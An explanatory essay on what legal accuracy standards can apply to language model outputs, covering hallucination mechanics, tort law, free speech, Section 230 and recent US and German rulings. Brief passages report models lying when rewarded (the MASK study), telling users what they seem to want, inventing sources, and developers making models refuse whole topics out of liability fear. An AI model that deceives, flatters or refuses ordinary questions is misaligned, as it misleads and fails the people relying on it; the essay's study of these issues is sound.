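# What legal standards of accuracy can reasonably be demanded of language model outputs

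## How false output arises and what a legal standard of accuracy is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, as do the AI summaries that now appear above many search results. Some of this text is false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A legal standard of accuracy is a rule that determines who, if anyone, is legally responsible for the harm a hallucination causes.

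Courts have started to work out such rules, but so far with little agreement. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host about whom ChatGPT had fabricated an allegation in reply to a journalist. In June 2026 a German court ruled against Google, whose AI summaries had falsely described two publishers as scams with a history of fraud. Google argued that the notice under its results ("AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses") freed it from liability (Boyd, *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, 2026). The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and treated the summaries as Google's own commercial expression, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Google planned to appeal.

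### Why fluent text can be false

Developers train a model on a large body of text, most of it from the Web, and adjust it until it gives high probability to the words that come next in that text. When a user types a question, the software places it after a set of standing instructions, called a pre-prompt in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). The model computes a probability for each possible next word. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

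No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the model is trained to produce plausible continuations rather than true ones. When the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks fluent and confident. The textbook also attributes false output to mistakes in the training text, which the model can reproduce, and to developers later tuning their models towards answers that people like, sometimes because they wish those answers were true.

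Language models are much more likely to get some facts wrong than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast country capitals with birthdays. Capitals appear repeatedly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be worked out from patterns in the rest of the text. The form of a date is easy to learn, however, so the model produces a well-formed but wrong date. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Their analysis finds that the first stage of training pushes models towards such errors even if every sentence in the training text is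 true. Whether any of these errors must remain in a finished product is a separate question.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by outputting "I don't know". Most tests work against this by counting an abstention as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

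False output also depends on how the question is asked, and ordinary users often leave out details. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five openly available models, once in full and once with the key name or detail removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). When the question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered the rest, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. These were mid-sized models with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

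Many chatbots now search before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds documents that match the question, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them. This can greatly reduce fabrication. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes a test in which models had to match medical terms to codes in SNOMED, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Without retrieval, the models produced codes that do not exist in 11% to 19% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up. With retrieval, the rate fell sharply for every model, although Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet still produced one nonexistent code each. The measure is lenient because it does not count a real code attached to the wrong disease as an error.

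Retrieval also changes the kind of error that remains. A model can misread a good document or rely on a bad one, and Sadeddine and colleagues note that models sometimes attribute invented answers to real sources, or invent the source. A judge who has both the retrieved document and the answer can check whether the document supports the answer, which is impossible when the answer came from the model's training alone.

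### Two wrong answers and four parties

Two invented cases will help compare the rules. In the first, a woman asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website how much of her prescription drug she may take. The answer gives ten times the correct dose. She takes it and ends up in hospital. In the second, a homeowner who needs a kitchen rewired asks a general-purpose chatbot about a local electrician by name. The answer falsely states that he has a conviction for fraud, and the homeowner hires someone else.

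The woman could have checked the answer against the leaflet in the box, which gave the right dose, and the website may well have warned her that its chatbot makes mistakes. The electrician could not check the answer about him because he never saw it. He did not choose to use the chatbot, saw no disclaimer, and may never find out why customers stopped calling. Arguments based on the user's responsibility therefore apply far more to her case than to his.

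Four parties appear in these cases. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the business that offers it to the public, which is the pharmacy chain in the first case and may be the developer itself in the second. The user asks the question, and a third party is anyone else the output affects, such as the electrician. Statutes do not always divide these roles in the same way. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls a company a "provider" if it markets a system under its own name, whether it developed the system itself or had it developed.

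The split matters because either company can cause an error. The pharmacy may have written careless instructions for a sound model, or the developer may have sold it a model unfit for questions about doses. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for rules on false AI statements, would divide responsibility this way. It would generally penalise nobody where the system had merely received misleading information from elsewhere.

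### Truth, honesty and calibration

"Accuracy" in this debate can mean at least three things. A claim is true if it matches the world. A system is honest if it says what it has grounds to believe. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true.

An answer can be honest but false, or dishonest but true. If the chatbot repeated a wrong dose from a medical reference it had retrieved, its answer was honest despite being false. If the model reliably gave the correct dose when asked neutrally but a tenfold dose when the user seemed to want a bigger one, the false answer was dishonest and had a quite different cause.

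Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. The researchers then put each model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as drafting a press release, and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Because the prompts were designed to provoke lies and the models date from early 2025 or before, the study doesn't show how often chatbots lie in daily use today. It does show that a developer can improve a model's accuracy without improving its honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, gives weaker evidence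 for this. More factual models were on the whole slightly more honest, but GPT-5 scored highest for factuality and lowest for honesty.

A law against dishonesty would miss most hallucinations, because they don't contradict anything the system had grounds to believe. Evans and colleagues also warn that if false statements are advantageous and only dishonesty is penalised, training may produce a system that believes the falsehoods. They prefer a rule about truth, limited to "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that a system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such.

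Calibration is a property of many statements taken together. Kalai and colleagues borrow the comparison with weather forecasting, where a single dry afternoon cannot refute a forecast of a "70% chance of rain". A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. One who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right about how often it rains but will not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

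Most chatbot answers don't give a percentage for confidence, so readers have to judge by the wording. A hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, whereas a disclaimer warns generally that the system's output may be wrong. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was a reason for extra caution. But unhedged answers were still wrong too often for readers to trust them just because they had no hedge.

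### The legal vocabulary

Most of the relevant law is tort law, the part of private law that deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. The injured person brings the case and only has to show that each element of the claim is more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than the "beyond a reasonable doubt" required in criminal cases.

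To succeed in negligence, the woman in hospital would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting carelessly, and that the breach injured her. Her injury is clear, but causation would be harder to prove if, say, her doctor had already given her the same wrong figure. The hardest element is likely to be breach, which depends on fault. A defendant is at fault if it took less care than a reasonable party in its position would have taken, even if it sincerely tried to be careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* gives the example of a farmer whose hayrick was in danger of catching fire. He tried to reduce the risk, but made it worse and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

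Under strict liability, a defendant is responsible for a harmful error however much care it took. Someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure "full stop", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while a driver has a duty not to injure negligently. US law also applies strict liability to sellers of defective products, partly because a business can often bear or insure the loss better than its customer.

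Negligence law protects against physical injury and property damage more readily than against financial loss. If the chatbot had given bad tax advice, the user would probably need a narrower claim, negligent misstatement (called negligent misrepresentation in the US), which covers careless false information that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. This claim is of little use to the electrician, who did not rely on any false information.

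The electrician's claim is for defamation, which is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms a person's or company's reputation. In the United States, proving negligence can be enough for a private person (The Daily Record, 2025), but a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters lost on these elements. According to Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026), the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, that Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he had shown no damages. The electrician has a stronger case than Walters on the first point if the homeowner had no reason to doubt the answer, and he can point to a lost job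 as evidence of damages.

A successful claimant usually receives damages, which are money for harm already done. A court can instead issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common-law courts such as those of the United States do so only in a limited range of cases. An injunction would not help the woman in hospital, but the electrician might value it more than money, since the next homeowner who types in his name may get the same answer.

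### The candidate standards and how to test them

Five rules are in serious contention.

- No special liability: whoever acts on a false answer ordinarily bears the loss, much as the reader of a mistaken book does.
- Strict liability for error: the company pays for the harm a false answer causes, whatever precautions it took.
- Reasonable care: the company pays only if it was less careful than a reasonable company in its position would have been.
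- Calibrated statements of confidence: the company answers for output that expresses more confidence than the system's record supports.
- A public duty of truthfulness: companies owe society at large, as well as the people they injure, a duty to build models that tell the truth.

The best-known statement of the last of these is *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter et al., 2024). It is about "careless speech", subtle inaccuracies that wear down shared knowledge over time and may never injure any one person badly enough to sue.

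Each rule must be feasible, but the conditions for that differ. Strict liability makes a developer pay for errors without requiring it to eliminate them, so it can work even if perfection is out of reach, provided courts can tell what was false and what harm followed. A reasonable care rule requires that somebody know which precautions work. A calibration rule needs measurements over thousands of answers, and it protects the woman with the prescription only if she takes hedges seriously.

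Each rule also has to give good incentives. Deterring people from creating dangers is one of the oldest explanations for tort liability, and economists of law add that the right number of accidents is seldom zero, because precautions also use resources. A developer who fears liability for false answers can make its model more accurate or have it refuse whole classes of questions. The public loses little if the model refuses to discuss the criminal records of private tradesmen, but a model that refuses every question about drug doses also turns away people who would have received the right number.

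## The case against liability for the content of information

Readers harmed by acting on a mistake in a book have usually had to bear the loss themselves. Defenders of this rule argue that a wrong fact differs from a physical defect, such as a loose wheel, because a reader can check the fact against other sources before acting on it. They also argue that writers who had to pay for every mistake would soon avoid any subject on which a mistake could hurt someone, and the public would lose a great deal of correct advice along with the wrong. If applied to language models without exceptions, the rule would deny compensation to both the woman who took ten times her dose and the electrician with the invented fraud conviction.

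### The mushroom guide and the horseradish poultice

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went picking and relied on the descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, an American publisher that had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on every claim.

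The court first considered strict liability, and distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. Strict liability suits tyres and insecticides partly because buyers cannot protect themselves against some defects. The court thought that applying it to words would have quite different effects, since people might stop sharing what they know. It repeated a New York court's question about whether any author would want to risk liability for explaining how to cut trees or keep bees.

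The mushroom pickers proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that give instructions for dangerous activities. The court called this limit illusory because ideas are so often tied to action. The pickers also compared the guide to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The court took this argument more seriously but answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for may also resemble the compass, a remark that did not affect the outcome in 1991 but does little to help a chatbot company today.

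The court held that a publisher has no duty under negligence law to investigate whether its books are accurate. It also refused to require a warning, because Putnam could not have known what to warn about without checking the text, which it had no duty to do. A publisher can take on such a duty voluntarily, and the court distinguished an earlier case against the magazine *Good Housekeeping* on that ground, because the magazine had examined a product and given it a seal of guarantee.

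European law reached a similar result on strict liability, but on different grounds. An Austrian newspaper ran a column by an expert in herbal medicine who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which the EU has since revised. The court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper merely its medium, so a mistake about horseradish was not a defect in the newspaper itself.

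Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, illustrates the distinction by noting that the publisher might have been strictly liable if toxic ink had caused the rash. Mantrov reads the judgment as covering books and journals too, whether or not the publisher had editorial control over the text. The Court went further than the American judges in one respect, by ruling out strict liability under the directive even for the author. But it left the injured reader free to sue on other grounds, including fault.

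The woman's case looks much like the Austrian one. In both, health advice about a separate physical thing contained a wrong quantity. But a newspaper with a wrong number in it is still a sound newspaper, while a chatbot on a pharmacy's website exists to answer questions and fails at that purpose when it recommends ten times the right dose.

### The free speech argument

The case against liability also has constitutional support in the United States. The fullest current defence of AI companies is *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), by Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation. It relies on *Winter* and on the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement with factual errors about him. Alabama's courts held that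 the First Amendment restrains governments and does not apply to private lawsuits. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a court that orders a speaker to pay damages is using the power of the state. It also reasoned that "erroneous statement is inevitable in free debate", so a rule that punished every error would deter people from saying true things as well.

False speech can lose its protection when the speaker was also at fault, but not merely because it is false. *Sullivan*, for example, allows public officials to recover damages for falsehoods published with actual malice.

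Tone argues that fear of liability would silence AI companies even more than newspapers. Unlike a newspaper editor, a developer cannot read everything before it goes out, so it would protect itself by refusing to discuss whole subjects, starting with the practical and medical questions on which users most want help. The volume of output supports the claim that developers cannot review every answer. Schneier and Sanders, who favour liability, put Google's searches at more than 5 trillion a year. It is less certain that developers would avoid whole subjects, because they could test their models on thousands of drug questions, for example, and correct the errors without refusing to discuss drugs.

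Tone also compares a chatbot's advice with advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, since a competent adult can accept or reject what he hears. Tone cites the law professor Jane Bambauer's remark that courts tend to treat generally available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives a warranty. Tone thinks chatbot users are similarly warned, because chatbots are well known to hallucinate.

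All this assumes that a model's output is speech, which US courts have not settled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service lets users chat with fictional characters, after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida said it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. FIRE filed a brief objecting. As *The Listener’s First Amendment* recounts, the court did accept that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. It also let claims over defective design and failure to warn proceed, treating the chatbot as a product for those claims without deciding that it was one. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the question.

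Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Bloomberg Government that chatbot output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). The Munich court that ruled against Google in June 2026 similarly described an AI's opinion as the result of an algorithm and not of anyone's conviction, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

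The better answer to Bergman focuses on the people who read the output. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human readers, even though the AI is not human. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) adds that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, applies the same reasoning to sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. These bans target speech for its content, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and Barthold expects the bans to fail it.

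These are good arguments against censorship, but they don't justify immunity when a model gives the wrong dose. A psychiatrist's advice is also speech, and Tone accepts that a psychiatrist owes patients a duty of care. A court could strike down a ban on medical chatbots and still let the woman in hospital claim damages for a careless answer.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

AI companies might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The protection covers only content that somebody else supplied. If a customer posts a false review of the electrician on a review site, the electrician can sue the customer but not the site.

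Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) made an early argument for extending Section 230 to chatbots, treating them as neutral tools. It drew on a case about Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. The court denied protection for menus that allegedly led users to discriminate, but upheld it for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. A chatbot's prompt box is just as blank. But users of Roommates.com wrote the comments that other people read, whereas the homeowner only asked about an electrician and did not supply the fraud conviction in the answer.

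Jess Miers, the law professor who made the neutral-tools argument in 2023, has since changed her mind. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she describes chatbots as expressing their developers' own editorial framing, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the output and puts them outside Section 230. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, also thinks it gives no defence when ChatGPT creates the content. GZERO Media reported that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during oral argument.

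Miers's change of mind shows a tension between the two defences. The more a company insists that its model's answers are its own protected expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them. A company can ease the tension by basing its First Amendment defence on its users' right to receive information, but it would still need to show that another party wrote the answer.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, points out that treating the chatbot itself as the other "content provider" would leave a libelled person with no recourse "against anyone". When a review site has immunity, the libelled person can still sue the reviewer. But a chatbot has no assets and cannot be a defendant, so immunity for the company behind it would remove the only realistic defendant.

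Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' prompts, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers, and the judge held that Section 230 protected the company.

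The law professor Eric Goldman, who analyses both rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), offers one reading of *Bouck* in which the statute may cover material that a model copies verbatim from a user or a source, but not anything the model adds. On that reading, Google would have a defence if its summary quoted a false sentence from somebody's website, but not if the summary included a fraud conviction that appears in no source. A loose paraphrase that turns "accused" into "convicted" probably wouldn't be covered either, since the model added the harmful word.

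*Bouck* is a weak precedent. The judge was ruling on allegations, and in June he dismissed the case for another reason. The investors had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the advertisements. But if it had, they were suing over Meta's own false statements about securities, and a federal statute bars such claims under state law.

In a more typical hallucination case, the filmmaker and activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation after its AI tools allegedly fabricated accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. According to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google sought dismissal on the grounds of damages, publication to third parties and actual malice, but did not invoke Section 230. It even assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The court refused to dismiss the case in July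 2026 but took no position on that assumption.

There is still a case for keeping some protection. Reason opposes a 2023 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to deny Section 230 protection to all generative AI, on the grounds that it would deter small companies and ignore the user's part in what a model writes. Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, and she too finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards. The woman and the homeowner, however, asked ordinary questions and did not try to defeat any safeguards.

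### Whether a publisher's reasons fit a company that supplies the answer

Putnam's position was strong because it had only distributed the book. Verifying it would have meant redoing the British authors' work, and the court found nothing in a publisher's role that required this. A developer is much more closely connected to its model's answers, because it selected the training text, tuned and tested the model, and can change how the model answers future users.

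Defenders can reply that courts have protected companies that produced the inaccurate information themselves, as well as distributors. *Winter* cites decisions in favour of Standard & Poor's, over inaccurate financial publications, and *The Wall Street Journal*, over a wrong description of some bonds. However, the claimants in those cases were investors who had lost money, and negligence law is more willing to compensate physical injury. The companies also had not answered an individual's question about what she should do.

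The *Winter* court objected to liability in the absence of fault or "a special undertaking or responsibility", and the pharmacy chain arguably gave such an undertaking by inviting customers to ask about their prescriptions. Its chatbot is far more like the pharmacist at the counter than a stranger beside a trench. Tone leaves room for liability here, noting that the First Amendment may apply differently when a chatbot serves as an interface with a business. The rule against liability is stronger if the customer put the same question to a general-purpose chatbot that made no claim to medical expertise, especially if the leaflet in the box gave the correct dose.

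Even then, the argument from checking depends on her making a considerable effort. People ask about a dose because they don't know it, so they can't tell a wrong number from a right one by looking at it. To check the answer, she must look it up elsewhere, which is the work she wanted the chatbot to save her. Whether users do this in practice is an empirical question, but a company that sells convenience has weak grounds to complain when they don't.

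The argument fails altogether for the electrician, who never saw the answer. The homeowner could have checked it but had little reason to, since a false accusation did him no harm and he could easily hire someone else.

The older law never made people in the electrician's position bear the loss. *Winter* named libel among the laws that still govern the content of books. Some defenders of AI speech accept the same limit. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many chatbot outputs are protected speech, but he accepts in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that the law may punish some demonstrably false statements by chatbots. Tone's article is mainly about users who come to harm after talking to a chatbot. The comparisons to a book and a stranger don't justify denying the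 electrician a claim, because someone who falsely called him a fraudster in print or in conversation could face a defamation claim. His main difficulty would be proving fault, because he can't know how the model came to connect his name with a crime.

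## The case for strict liability

Strict liability would spare the electrician the difficulty of proving fault. He would only have to show that the answer was false and that he lost work because of it.

Supporters of strict liability first point out that the company both shapes its model's answers and collects the subscription fees or advertising revenue. The electrician earned nothing from the homeowner's question and could not have made the answer safer.

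Negligence is also hard to prove. The company holds the records that could show whether it was careless. Even with full access to them, an expert often can't trace a false sentence to a particular training document or design decision. Some careless companies would therefore escape liability, and their victims would bear the loss.

Finally, a company that expects to pay compensation for some wrong answers each year can add the cost to its price. Suppose a chatbot with ten million subscribers causes €20 million of harm a year. Compensating for all of it would cost €2 per subscriber. Without compensation, the few people harmed bear the whole €20 million, and some of them, like the electrician, never used the chatbot.

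### Why a chart was a product and a book was not

US courts have accepted this reasoning for one kind of printed information, aeronautical charts. Jeppesen publishes charts that show pilots the route and minimum heights for landing when they cannot see the ground. In November 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines crew using one of these charts flew into high ground on the approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The airline's insurer settled with the families and then sued Jeppesen.

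In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that Jeppesen's approach chart was defective, although its words and figures were correct. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size. A pilot could easily assume that they shared a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other only 3. Jeppesen had taken data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned it into a misleading picture that a pilot could take in at a glance.

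Other decisions extended the rule. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport in West Virginia had a complete instrument landing system. The Second Circuit reasoned that a company that mass-produces charts should bear the cost of accidents their defects cause, and can insure against it as a cost of production. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the government had designed a faulty landing procedure for an airport in Alaska, and Jeppesen had reproduced it accurately. The Ninth Circuit still upheld strict liability, because Jeppesen had turned the procedure into its own product.

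The same court later refused to extend the rule to the mushroom guide in *Winter*, calling charts technical tools. That label explains little by itself, but people do use charts and guidebooks differently. A pilot in cloud flies at the height given on the chart and has no time to check it elsewhere, while someone with a mushroom guide has to compare a description with the mushroom in her hand and judge whether they match.

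Under this test, the pharmacy chatbot's answer is more like the chart. The woman asks for a number, gets one and acts on it. If the chatbot's software retrieves the official leaflet and the model restates it, the company is also doing roughly what Jeppesen did with the government's data. An essay by the same model on the causes of the First World War is more like a book. A general-purpose chatbot produces both, so a court would have to look at the particular answer and how the company invited people to use it.

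*Saloomey* also gives the defence an argument. The court distinguished mass-produced charts from data a firm supplies under an individually tailored service, which may not count as a product. A chatbot's answer is tailored in that the model composes it for one person. But the company sells the same system to everybody and no professional considers the individual case, so the service only slightly resembles an architect drawing up plans for a client.

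The chart cases are of little help to the electrician because they arose from plane crashes, and the First Amendment limits strict liability for harm to reputation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers or broadcasters that defame private individuals. Later decisions left some doubt about whether this rule covers statements of purely private concern, which might include a remark about a local tradesman.

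### Munich and the invented link to scams

German law gives people in the electrician's position a remedy that does not depend on fault, and German courts have begun to apply it to AI. In the most fully reasoned example, LG München I (2026), Munich Regional Court I ruled on 28 May for two publishers that Google's AI Overview summaries had described as scams.

When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for the suggested search opened with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies that trap people in subscriptions, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised victims on what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers.

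The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google replied the same day that it could not process the complaint and referred them to an online form. They then used the form, but a similar overview still appeared on 10 February.

The publishers relied on a rule that lets people stop an interference with their rights even if the person responsible is not at fault. The case depended on the distinction between direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, and indirect interferers, who only contribute to it. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains this distinction in English. German courts treat a search engine that lists other people's pages as an indirect interferer, so it has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

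Google asked for this lighter treatment, but the court refused because Google's system had written an answer in its own words and under its own headings instead of just listing links. The court gave more weight to the fact that the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It also noted that the publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages, who had never accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took investigation to disprove.

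Google also cited earlier decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which excuse search engines from checking the pages they list. That court had reasoned that the Web would be unusable without search engines and that their operators have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to the overviews, because people can find their way around the Web with links alone and Google can compare its own summary with the underlying pages without contacting anyone.

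At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court held that a speaker is still responsible for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers, where some readers see only the front page. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

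According to Boyd, Google relied on the notice that AI can make mistakes. The judgment does not discuss that notice, and the court found no warning of unreliability in the overview itself. A company could therefore argue that a prominent warning changes how readers understand an answer, although the court's reasoning about further research would count against that argument.

The burden of proof may help claimants almost as much as the absence of a fault requirement. The publishers did supply a sworn statement that they had no connection with the subscription-trap companies, but Google had to show that other damaging factual claims were probably true, such as the claim that the publishers demanded money from customers who had already paid. It offered customer reviews from rating sites, which the court found insufficient because nobody had verified them. Under this rule, the company would need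 evidence that the electrician has a conviction, and he would not have to prove that he has none.

Two of the publishers' requests failed. One concerned an alleged collaboration with a debt collection agency. The court did not think the allegation damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The other concerned a statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained that statement, and the court would not prohibit an opinion merely because readers might form it themselves.

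The judges suggested that a company might have to check a statement only after somebody has complained about it, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained. If higher courts adopt that limit, the rule will be much less strict than it first appears, because the electrician can't complain about an answer he doesn't know exists.

The ruling is also provisional, because the court granted an interim injunction. By early December, no decision had been reported on the appeal that Google announced in June, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

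Another court has since followed Munich. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor and former professor about whom AI Mode, the part of Google's search that answers questions with AI-written text, gave false answers. They said he had been suspended from work, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. He notified Google twice, and Google declined to act. On 24 September 2026, less than four weeks after he had learned of the answers, Aachen Regional Court prohibited them. The court observed that Google would have found the mistake if it had put his objections to its own AI. Because Google knew of the problem, this case, too, leaves open whether a company is liable before anyone complains.

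A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI overviews and answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court dismissed the claim because the search company neither steered the texts' content nor gave the impression that they were its own commercial communication.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin court applied trademark law, under which the question is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication. The texts also summarised comparisons that actually appeared on other websites, and the claimant had made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice.

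The German law firm Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) points out that the summaries depend on users' prompts and outside sources, and warns that attributing all of them to the provider could lead to overly restrictive moderation. This is a reasonable defence of a faithful summary, but a much weaker one of an accusation that appears in no source, because there is no other author to hold responsible.

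### Hamm and the clinic's chatbot

Google was sued over a system it had built, but most businesses with a chatbot on their website did not build theirs. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dealt with a case about one such business on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify is a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website confirmed, when asked, that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to further questions, it also called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had any specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist in Germany. A consumer association sued under the law against misleading commercial practices.

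Aesthetify replied that it could not have foreseen the answers. It said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own material, such as website texts and frequently asked questions. Nobody disputed that this material contained no false claims about the two men. The website did advertise the real specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, so a plausible explanation is that the model attached one of those titles to the two men.

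The court judged Aesthetify's control over its chatbot by what the company did after the association complained, so it did not need to know how the error arose. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, instructed it to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress that word in its answers. This stopped the false claims, which the court took as proof that the company had enough control for the chatbot's answers to count as its own conduct. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* presents this as the main holding.

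This use of a repair as evidence is less unfair than it may look, because the court was using it to establish control. A filter for one known word shows that a business can stop an error once it has heard of it, but not that it could have predicted the error. US federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but they may admit it to prove control when the defendant disputes that.

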